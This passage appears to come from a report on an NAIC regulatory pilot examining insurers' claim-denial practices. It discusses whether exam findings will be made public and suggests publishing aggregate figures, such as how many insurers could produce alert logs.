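Customers may never hear what examiners find in the pilot. Officials promised public updates but acknowledged that some information might remain confidential, InsuranceNewsNet reported. At a February meeting, one speaker stressed the importance of regular public reports on experience with the pilot (NAIC, 2026). Regulators could publish totals without naming companies, such as how many insurers could produce an alert log and in how many sampled denials the reviewer had opened the medical file.
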